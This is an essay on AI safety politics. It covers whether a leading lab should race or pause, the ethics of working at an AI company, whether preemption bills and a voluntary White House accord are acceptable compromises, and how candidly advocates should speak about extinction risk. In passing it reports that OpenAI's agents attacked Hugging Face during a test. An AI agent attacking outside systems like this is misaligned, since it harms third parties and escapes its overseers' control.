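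The downside of Irving's plan depends on how long the company waits. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. A pause of a few weeks would do little harm but would give rivals hardly any time to respond. A pause of six months might be long enough for negotiations, but it could use up the whole lead. The company would also have to decide what counts as others following, so some of the ambiguity Irving wants to avoid would return when it is time to restart.

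Anthropic tried something a little like this in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presented the essay revealing the delay as a sequel to the September one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, as Irving recommends.

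The AI Futures Project was less impressed by the delay. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group thinks another Anthropic experiment matters more, in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

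Two or three days is a poor result for a halt, but Anthropic's stated aim was to have more time for security and alignment, and the forecast doesn't measure what it did with that time. The delay shows that a leading company can put off a training run without an agreement or a crisis. It provides little evidence about Irving's main claim, because Anthropic didn't ask anyone to follow and planned to restart in January whatever its rivals did. If the forecasters are right, Anthropic also lost very little progress, so the delay is weak evidence about how much a company would lose in a longer pause.

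### The race that the fallback resembles

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a longtime admirer of Alexander, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback is functionally "basically the exact same thing" as the race it is meant to make safer. Some American technologists openly want their side to build powerful AI first and dominate. In Buterin's view, Alexander's tone is much more careful, but the plan is also for the good people to build it quickly, before the bad people do. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his argument.

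Buterin tests a strategy by asking what would happen if everybody followed it. Alexander himself once argued for "asymmetric weapons", which work better for people who are right. Logical debate is one, at least in good conditions, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing to build AI is like violence in this respect. Any company can decide that it is the careful one and speed up. If several do, each will see the others' acceleration as a reason for its own.

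Alexander replied that he supports bargaining and has said repeatedly that he would prefer a pause. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to arrange one. But he denied that the next step after an honest attempt to bargain should be to press the better side to give up.

Alexander's plan differs from a plain race because he wants the leader to slow down near the end and use its lead to work on safety. Whether this matters in practice depends on how big the lead is. A company with a year's lead could do a great deal of alignment work before it had to release anything, but with only three weeks, the plan would be very hard to distinguish from the race that Buterin describes. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks that Anthropic is roughly following Alexander's plan and will probably end up with a lead of less than a month.

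CA23 criticizes Anthropic but credits it with some things that a company that had stopped might not achieve. Commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei says his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors will have to match, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

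An agreement among the companies would answer much of Buterin's objection, because each could then slow down without relying on its own claim to be the good one. Leaders of other large AI companies joined Amodei's call in September, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Alexander's second choice therefore looks more realistic than if Anthropic alone wanted to slow down.

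But companies that all want to slow down may still disagree about how much, and about how to check that everyone has done so. Anthropic could delay its own training run without agreeing with its rivals on either question, which supports Irving's view that a company can pause more easily on its own terms.

### Surrender, or joining a second plot

Pace thinks Alexander's analogies are wrong because in all of them the better side is doing something acceptable. In one of Pace's alternatives, some drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens is also arming, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. The question is whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

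In another analogy, a hostile country is racing to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and take power from yours. A third country is racing to do the same first, and plans to disempower the hostile one afterwards. Pace also imagines a deadly addictive social network, with a rival that is just as deadly but plans to become safe once it has attracted everyone. In the last analogy, a company works on AI safety while its competitor builds a doomsday device. The company then starts building one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

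These analogies are better than Alexander's in one important respect, which is that the danger comes from what both sides are building, so a victory for the better side could still be a disaster. But the first two put the reader in charge of a government that can punish both sides. Such a government should restrain every AI company, careful or not, and Alexander agrees, since this would be part of the pause he wants. He and Pace disagree about what to do when no government will act.

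Only the doomsday company example puts the reader in an employee's place, and Pace doesn't say what happens after the employee leaves. If a competitor's device is much more likely to go off, and her work makes her own company's device safer, Alexander would say she should stay. If building any such device is forbidden, like the acts Walzer's absolutists refuse to perform, it doesn't matter which company's device is more dangerous. The comparison matters a little more if her job is to stop the device from going off than if it is to build it, because even a strict rule against building something dangerous need not forbid making it safer.

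### Staying on conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case of dirty hands that fits AI companies better than the ward boss case does. A new leader inherits an unjust war and wants to end it, but she continues it for a time because innocent people may suffer if she withdraws at once. This can be defensible only if she also works to change the circumstances that make it necessary. Otherwise, her appeal to necessity "should ring hollow".

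AI companies can claim to be in her position, since no single company can end the race. Amodei's support for laws that would bind Anthropic and the company's decision to let embedded evaluators in before anyone required it both count in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic chose to join the race rather than just inheriting it, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

An employee has less power than a leader. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the philosopher Victor Tadros's view that a person may join an unjust war to make the army fight with more restraint. It objects that one soldier will rarely have enough influence to make up for what the army will press him to do. A senior safety researcher has a better chance of having enough influence, because her field is small, she can refuse tasks and she can leave without a court martial. A junior engineer who joins a large team to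 make the company's culture more careful is in a position closer to the soldier's.

If a researcher stays because of the results she expects, she can write down in advance what would show she was wrong. She might decide to leave if the company releases a model after a failed safety test, or if managers ignore her team's findings twice in a row. She should show the list to someone outside the company, because her salary and her friends there will give her reasons to revise it. This also addresses the candidate's worry that he could not trust his own motives for making the deal.

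The same test applies to her employer. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say in that passage what evidence would convince the company, or whether it would still stop if its competitors did not.

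## Which compromises are unacceptable

A researcher can set her own conditions for staying at an AI company, but an advocate who wants a law needs the votes of people who want something else. She will probably have to compromise, which means accepting less than she thinks right because another party disagrees.

A compromise differs from a consensus in that each side gives something up. If a senator and an advocate both want companies to report accidents, and the senator passes a law requiring it, they have acted on a consensus. Gutmann and Thompson (2013), in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, call it a common mistake to think that a compromise requires common ground. People who share very little can still compromise if each prefers the deal to no deal.

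Compromise is also different from surrender. In *Indecent Compromise* (2006), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that a threat coerces people only if they understand it as a threat. He discusses the agreement of September 1938 in which Britain, France and Italy let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, apparently never claimed that anyone had forced him to sign, so for Britain the agreement was a real compromise. For Czechoslovakia, which lost the territory without having a seat at the conference, it was coercion. A deal between legislators and AI companies can have the same defect, since most of the people who bear the risk have no part in the negotiations.

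### Margalit's rotten compromises

Margalit generally approves of compromise, especially for the sake of peace. The New York Review of Books quotes him describing his book as a pursuit of "just a peace, rather than of a just peace". He would accept an unfair settlement if it ended a war.

Margalit's exception is the rotten compromise, which he defines as "an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime", meaning a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Commonweal quotes his rule that such a compromise "must be avoided, come what may". According to Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*, he compares a rotten clause to a cockroach in the soup, because an otherwise good bargain can't make up for it.

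Margalit's rule is absolute because he thinks a regime of cruelty and humiliation attacks "our shared humanity", on which morality itself depends. A deal's moral benefits cannot justify it if the deal damages the basis for calling anything a moral benefit. Most political goods, by contrast, can be traded. The Key Reporter's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* gives his example of Thomas Jefferson, who bought Louisiana although the US Constitution gave him no power to buy land.

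A compromise can be rotten because of its terms, like the clauses of the US Constitution that protected slavery, or because of the partner. Avishai Margalit's main example of the second kind is the 1938 Munich agreement with Nazi Germany. Transferring a border region from one country to another is not always monstrous, but this transfer strengthened a regime whose purpose was cruelty.

The wartime alliance with Stalin is a harder case for Margalit. The National's *Let's not make a deal* recounts that Roosevelt and Churchill considered it acceptable because it would help defeat Hitler. Margalit is more willing to excuse this deal than the one at Munich. Stalin's government was extremely cruel, but Margalit thinks that, unlike the Nazis, it did not exclude whole groups from humanity on principle.

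This distinction leads to the main objection to his theory. The alliance helped to keep Stalin in power, so on the plain definition it was an agreement that maintained an inhuman regime. Margalit can excuse it only by ranking one evil below another. Prisoners in Stalin's camps might have found that ranking hard to accept, and "come what may" was supposed to stop politicians from making such comparisons.

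### The campaigning mindset and the governing mindset

Few offers to AI safety advocates resemble the Munich Agreement. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson worry that politicians refuse more ordinary bargains too often. In *The Mindsets of Political Compromise*, they describe an uncompromising mindset, in which politicians stand on principle and mistrust their opponents. This suits a campaign, because voters want to know what a candidate stands for. Governing requires a compromising mindset, in which politicians adapt their principles and respect their opponents. Gutmann and Thompson think American politicians have trouble switching to this mindset because they now campaign all the time.

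Their two main examples are the tax reform of 1986 and the health care reform of 2010. In 1986 Republicans got a cut in the top income tax rate from 50% to 28%, and Democrats got fewer loopholes and higher taxes on companies. Neither party would have written that law alone. The health care law passed with no Republican votes, so the final bargains were mostly among Democrats, who dropped the government-run insurance plan that many of them wanted.

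Gutmann and Thompson also argue that refusing a compromise favours the status quo, which includes whatever follows from doing nothing. Their example in *Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson urge compromise in U.S. politics* (2012) is the 2011 fight over raising the federal debt limit. If Congress had refused every deal, the economy would not have stayed as it was. The argument is strong for AI, because companies keep training more capable models while an advocate waits for a better bill.

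However, a compromise can also protect the status quo. If Congress forbids the states to regulate AI in exchange for a weak national rule, the deal may prevent more change than it causes. Gutmann and Thompson could reply that they recommend a willingness to compromise, not accepting every deal. That is fair, but then the mindset doesn't help an advocate who is already willing to compromise decide whether to accept a particular offer. She also isn't governing, so she can keep asking for more and let senators, who have to vote on the bill as it stands, settle for less.

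### Can a risk of extinction make a compromise rotten?

Margalit writes about regimes of cruelty and humiliation, so applying his category to a bargain that lets a risk of extinction continue is an inference from his reasons rather than a claim he makes.

Margalit's reasons give the inference some support. If an attack on shared humanity is so bad that no gain can justify it, ending humanity seems at least as bad. He also singles out the Nazis because they treated some people as not counting morally. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a 10% chance of death on everybody, without asking, could say that the companies treat everybody this way. And a deal that gives those companies legal certainty may strengthen them, as the Munich agreement strengthened Hitler.

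People inflict cruelty and humiliation on each other deliberately. An executive who builds a dangerous model isn't trying to degrade anyone, and would die with everyone else if it caused extinction. Accidental extinction could be the worst event in history without involving an inhuman regime.

An absolute rule would also forbid far too much. It would rule out a law that cut the risk from 10% to 5%, because a 5% risk would remain. It would even rule out a global pause that had some chance of collapsing, so campaigners for a halt would have to reject their own goal.

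The extension is more plausible if it covers only deals that help keep the danger in place. A requirement to publish safety plans doesn't do this, since companies can already train their models without it. A twenty-year treaty that forbade every government from stopping AI development would do it, and an advocate who thought extinction likely could reasonably treat it as rotten. Margalit's reasons don't support a much broader extension. Most real offers fall between these two examples, so the advocate still has to look at the terms.

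### A federal law in exchange for state laws

The longest-running bargain in American AI politics concerns federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. They cut it to five years as a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The offer was easy to refuse because it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something*.

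Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" the same month and signed an executive order in December aiming at a national framework (Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Some Republicans resisted. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* lists the governors of Florida and Arkansas among the opponents, and Senator Josh Hawley blamed industry lobbying for the renewed push.

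By March 2026 Republicans were proposing different ways to override state AI laws. The White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave the states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would have set a federal floor, overriding state laws only where they conflicted with it and letting states pass stronger protections, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*. This difference matters more to an advocate than the word "preemption", because an advocate who accepts a floor gives up very little.

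In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered much more in return for a three-year override of state laws. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors every six months. Unlike the Illinois audits, these would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

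Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, to avoid rules that differ by state.

In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a stronger measure with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of compliance. The government could also block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe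 models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state laws and that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

| Proposal | What the states would lose | What they would get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed July 2025 | Most power to regulate AI, for ten years, later five | Almost nothing |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | National transparency rules, incident reports and licensed auditors |
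| Senate talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the extent unpublished | A duty of care and a federal power to block releases |

On 29 September Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. Two months later the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

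So refusal seems to have worked so far. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, California, New York and Illinois enacted safety laws that it might have blocked, and each later federal offer was better than the last. But the offers also improved because AI became more capable. Trahan said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the June draft. An advocate who refused in July 2025 can't take all the credit for the 2026 terms, or assume that the next refusal will bring a better offer.

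### What the June draft would give up

Bullock, who studies catastrophic risks from AI at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the June draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but the essay concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

The main argument for it is that a federal agency would have more capacity than the states. Under the Illinois law, companies will pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest, withdraw licences and set a minimum quality for safety plans. Bullock says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

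Bullock would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports that replaced state rules on the same subjects one for one, calling this "a very reasonable compromise". But the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, a phrase no earlier federal statute uses. Courts would probably consider what a state law does, not only how it is worded. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law did not allow states to. By similar reasoning, the draft could override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child abuse material, along with some state rules on chatbots for children.

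The larger loss would be future state laws. States could not tighten their rules on development in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when Bullock expects the dangers to be more obvious and stronger laws easier to pass. The California bill to cap computing power for self-improving AI would probably be lost too.

Under the draft, the states would get their power back after three years. If Congress passed it in early 2027, the override would last until early 2030, and on Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline the states would be without that power during the years that mattered most. Bullock also fears that Congress would leave the 2026 framework in place indefinitely, since federal laws have been much harder to pass than state ones.

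Refusing a compromise can also do harm, and Gutmann and Thompson's argument about the status quo applies here. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thinks that without a law, officials will keep improvising like this, case by case and on doubtful legal authority. A power that depends on one administration's preferences is a poor basis for a lasting pause, even if an advocate might welcome a government that can pull a dangerous model overnight.

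The June draft is therefore unacceptable because of its override, but a narrower override could make it acceptable. The Senate version might justify larger concessions, because a power to block models is much closer to what a pause needs than a power to read safety plans. However, blocking a release wouldn't stop a company from training a model or using it internally, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If the final text took away the states' power over training and gave the federal government power only over release, nobody would have clear authority over the stage at which that accident happened.

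### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI) signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the day that Everett and Gold reported the stalled Senate talks. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord as a sign that America would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

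The September text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the companies agreed with the White House in December. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

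Advocates gave up nothing in law, because the accord doesn't change state laws. They were not a party to it, and their consent wasn't needed. For Anthropic it looks like a compromise, since Dario Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models and the accord doesn't let them. Trump also used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is a drawback for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, although it might well have happened without the accord.

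The accord is easy to undo because a company can drop out without breaking the law, though breaking a promise to the president may be unpleasant for it. This weakness also makes the accord less dangerous than the June draft, because Congress and the states can still legislate.

It could still reduce the pressure on them to do so. The Senate talks stalled before the signing, so the accord didn't stall them, but it gives senators a reason not to hurry back. It could also lead to something stronger. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, and auditors hired this December could start work a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. If a company misses the January deadline and the White House does nothing, the optimistic view will be much harder to hold.

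An advocate can use the accord without praising it. In February, she can ask which companies have hired auditors, what the auditors are allowed to see and when they will report. If the answers are vague, she can cite them as an argument for a law.

### Questions to put to an offer

Neither theory gives her a formula, but together with these two bargains they suggest what she should ask before she agrees to anything:

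- Does the deal take away a power that somebody would need in order to stop AI development later? A cap on future state laws does. A new reporting duty usually doesn't.
- When does it end, and is that before or after the period she thinks most dangerous? An advocate who expects superintelligence by 2030 should treat a three-year override as close to permanent.
- Can people enforce what she is getting as easily as what she is giving up? Courts would enforce an override from the first day, while an agency might take years to write its rules and could then write weak ones.
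- What is likely to happen if she refuses? The answer shouldn't be "nothing", since companies will keep building and officials may improvise. She should also ask whether the other side needs a deal enough to come back with a better one.
- Who will bear the remaining risk, and did anybody at the table speak for them?
- Does she have to promise to stop asking for more? If she thinks the law leaves a serious chance of extinction, this may be the most expensive term in the deal, even though it costs the other side nothing to write.

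The simple bill that would make companies publish their safety plans does well on most of these. It leaves every government free to go further, and a later legislature can amend it. Its main danger is complacency, which an advocate can partly counter by saying publicly that the bill is not enough. If the legislator later adds a clause that bars states from regulating AI development for three years, he is offering a different bargain, and her agreement to the original bill shouldn't carry over.

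## Whether advocates must say everything they believe

An advocate who wants a ban on superintelligence can testify for a transparency bill without mentioning the ban. Even if everything she says is true, the legislators may still leave thinking that published safety plans would satisfy her. Some campaigners call this lying, while others consider it ordinary politics and think legislators will soon meet less often with an advocate who brings up extinction every time.

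Weber discusses truthfulness just before he defines the two ethics. He says that under an absolute ethic the duty to tell the truth has no exceptions, and that some Germans had therefore concluded they should publish all the documents about the war, especially those that blamed Germany. Eisner had done something like this in November 1918, when he released extracts from Bavarian diplomatic reports. Weber thought one-sided publication would stir up passions, obscure the truth and perhaps harm the nation for decades. He believed only a methodical inquiry "by non-partisans" could do any good.

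This passage does little to defend a discreet lobbyist. Weber objects to releasing only one side's documents, and his remedy is a fuller inquiry. He doesn't say that a politician may let people go on believing something false. If true statements can mislead when the speaker leaves out whatever would balance them, his warning applies equally to an advocate who presents a mild bill without mentioning her fears and to one who presents her fears without mentioning her doubts.

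### Silence among allies

In a 2023 forum post, Leahy and Gabe wrote that they kept hearing the same argument from people who worried about AI. These people believed that stopping AI progress would be good but infeasible, and that asking for it would damage their credibility on feasible proposals. They concluded that they should be tactical, without ever telling an outright lie. Leahy and Gabe replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

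They also thought the silence was bad strategy, because it stops allies from coordinating. Suppose a hundred people in the field privately want a stop and only five say so. A legislator will conclude that a stop is a fringe idea, and the other ninety-five will have one more reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Gabe said people often told them that most of the field disagreed with them. They blamed colleagues who had loudly praised "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models improve, while keeping quiet about wanting a stop.

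They think people should be honest even if honesty seems to raise the chance of catastrophe. That is an ethic of conviction, but they also defend it by its results, arguing that tactical speech has more unintended consequences than the speaker expects.

In the most popular reply, a commenter objected to the word "lying". The commenter argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and that this is dishonest only if she hides her preference elsewhere. The comparison is a fair objection to the word. But everyone knows what a wage is, and most people assume that wage campaigners would like more. Most legislators don't know how dangerous AI is, so they may treat an expert's request as evidence of the danger. If she asks only for annual reports, they may infer that the danger is small enough for annual reports to handle.

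Another commenter asked whether most people at the organisations Leahy and Gabe criticised really wanted a stop. Some probably didn't, and a rule that everyone must publicly support a stop would make people who honestly disagreed look as if they were hiding their views. The coordination argument applies only to people who already want a stop.

### Soares and the drafters of SB 1047

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues for candor mainly on the grounds that it works. He calls an advocate cowardly, whatever her tone, if she fears extinction but talks about a milder danger because she expects it to be better received. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official, however, was worried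 that superintelligence could kill everyone and that this could start in as little as three years.

His other evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. Soares himself reports that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. These responses suggest that officials will listen to a blunt warning, but in 2025 didn't yet think it was safe to repeat one in public.

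Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from its veto. Soares had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI threatens human extinction. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares thought politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance saw the bill only as an attempt to regulate a normal industry. He found this natural, since people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He concedes that both he and his friend read the evidence as support for what they already believed.

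In the replies to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill. It surely wouldn't have been the companies and investors who lobbied against the real one. Soares recalled expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this could be hindsight. If he is right, candour can lose a bill votes and still be worthwhile to someone who thinks the bill would achieve little. Senator Wiener wanted the bill to become law, so he had good reason not to risk those votes.

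### MIRI's policy

MIRI made bluntness its official communications policy in 2024. Several people had told its communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion, and build up credibility instead of losing it by sounding weird. MIRI rejected the advice for three reasons. First, many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, so there was a gap for someone candid. Second, MIRI believed that audiences are tired of political performance and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, it wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it thought they would never do so unless they understood why.

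These reasons lead to different advice for other groups. If MIRI is filling a gap, they can reasonably stay pragmatic, but if pragmatic speech can never produce strong enough laws, they are wasting their time. The first reason is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on MIRI's view that only a shutdown would be enough.

MIRI acknowledges that its policy may leave it "discounted or uninvited in the short term". Besides a shutdown, it asks governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the controls and procedures they would need if they ever decided to halt. So even an organisation this blunt also requests something more achievable than a shutdown, but it says openly what that request is for.

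### Reasons to hold back

An official who thinks a witness is exaggerating about extinction may stop trusting her on incident reports. MIRI takes this danger seriously too. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, one of its writers says that "respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not", and explains that MIRI published less than readers might have hoped because it checks its claims carefully. An advocate can accept the risk of looking odd while still working hard to avoid being wrong.

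Experts who speak bluntly in public will also contradict each other. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* criticises MIRI's leaders for putting the chance of doom far higher than almost everyone else who has thought seriously about it. If one group says that everyone will die and another says that careful work can prevent it, listeners have an excuse to ignore both. But the experts would disagree even if they kept quiet, and hiding the disagreement would mislead legislators about what experts think.

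A better reason for restraint is that many advocates are unsure. Soares thinks they get lost in arguments about whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and forget that they agree the situation is reckless. One person who leaned towards 25% replied that someone with this view can't honestly announce that the race is ridiculous and should stop, at least without saying what kind of stop, because some kinds would make things worse. The commenter compared such an announcement to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime had to end, which was true in a sense but left out what might replace it. Another commenter saw the opposite failure in people who would stop AI if they could, but worry about a harmful stop and end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive.

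Short slogans make this harder. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which jacobjacob published in 2023, Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says it feels "almost dishonest" to shout for a policy that he thinks has at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore replies that a slogan can leave out detail without being untrue, and that people take a broader message from "Pause AI" anyway, which is that AI is dangerous and there is something they can support. But she also mentions a protest organiser who was more confident that advocating a pause was good than that a pause itself was good. He had the reverse of the lobbyist's problem. He was publicly asking for more than he was sure he wanted, so a rule that advocates must say what they believe would constrain him too.

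### How audiences respond to warnings of extinction

Soares says people respond well to blunt warnings. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, and their results depend on whether they measure belief or willingness to act.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in America and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on worry about immediate harms. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points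 lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction, but this drop did not recur in the third study. In every group, people thought the immediate harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe.

An hour of argument can have a larger effect. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares spoke and answered questions for about an hour in all. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by about 12 points among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, and none of them lowered their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The study had no control group, the respondents had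 chosen to attend a talk on extinction risk, and they answered the second survey minutes after hearing Soares, its co-author, speak. The result for experts is consistent with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but not by enough to show that the articles had an effect.

Messages about extinction do much worse when researchers ask what would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last of six themes. This method ranks messages against each other, so it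 can't show how many people the existential risk messages would have moved on their own. The jobs theme has a problem too, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with political action.

A British trial supports the same conclusion. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

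Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create public demand for rules that would also help with their aim of reducing catastrophic risks. An advocate who follows this advice but cares about jobs mainly as a way to prevent extinction is doing what Soares objects to, and may also lose credibility with opponents who notice. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message works.

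She may not have to choose, however. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that all four groups found compelling. It begins with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face hack, and ends with catastrophe. The focus groups don't provide an effect size, and the story was meant to win support for guardrails rather than a halt. But the results suggest that an advocate can start with what her audience already cares about and still talk about what worries her most.

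All these experiments measured reactions within minutes or hours. An advocate who works with the same legislators for years also needs to know how they react if they learn later what she really wanted. Researchers could ask people to judge a transparency bill, telling some at the start that its sponsor also wants a ban and letting others discover this afterwards. If late discovery reduced trust much more than early disclosure reduced support for the bill, silence would be a poor strategy even for an advocate who saw nothing wrong with it.

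### Asking for a lot first

Some advocates hope that a demand for a ban will make a transparency law look modest. Psychologists call a version of this the door-in-the-face technique. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and about 17% agreed. Other students were first asked for much more, to counsel a young offender for two hours a week for at least two years. All of them refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Later studies have found a smaller effect on average.

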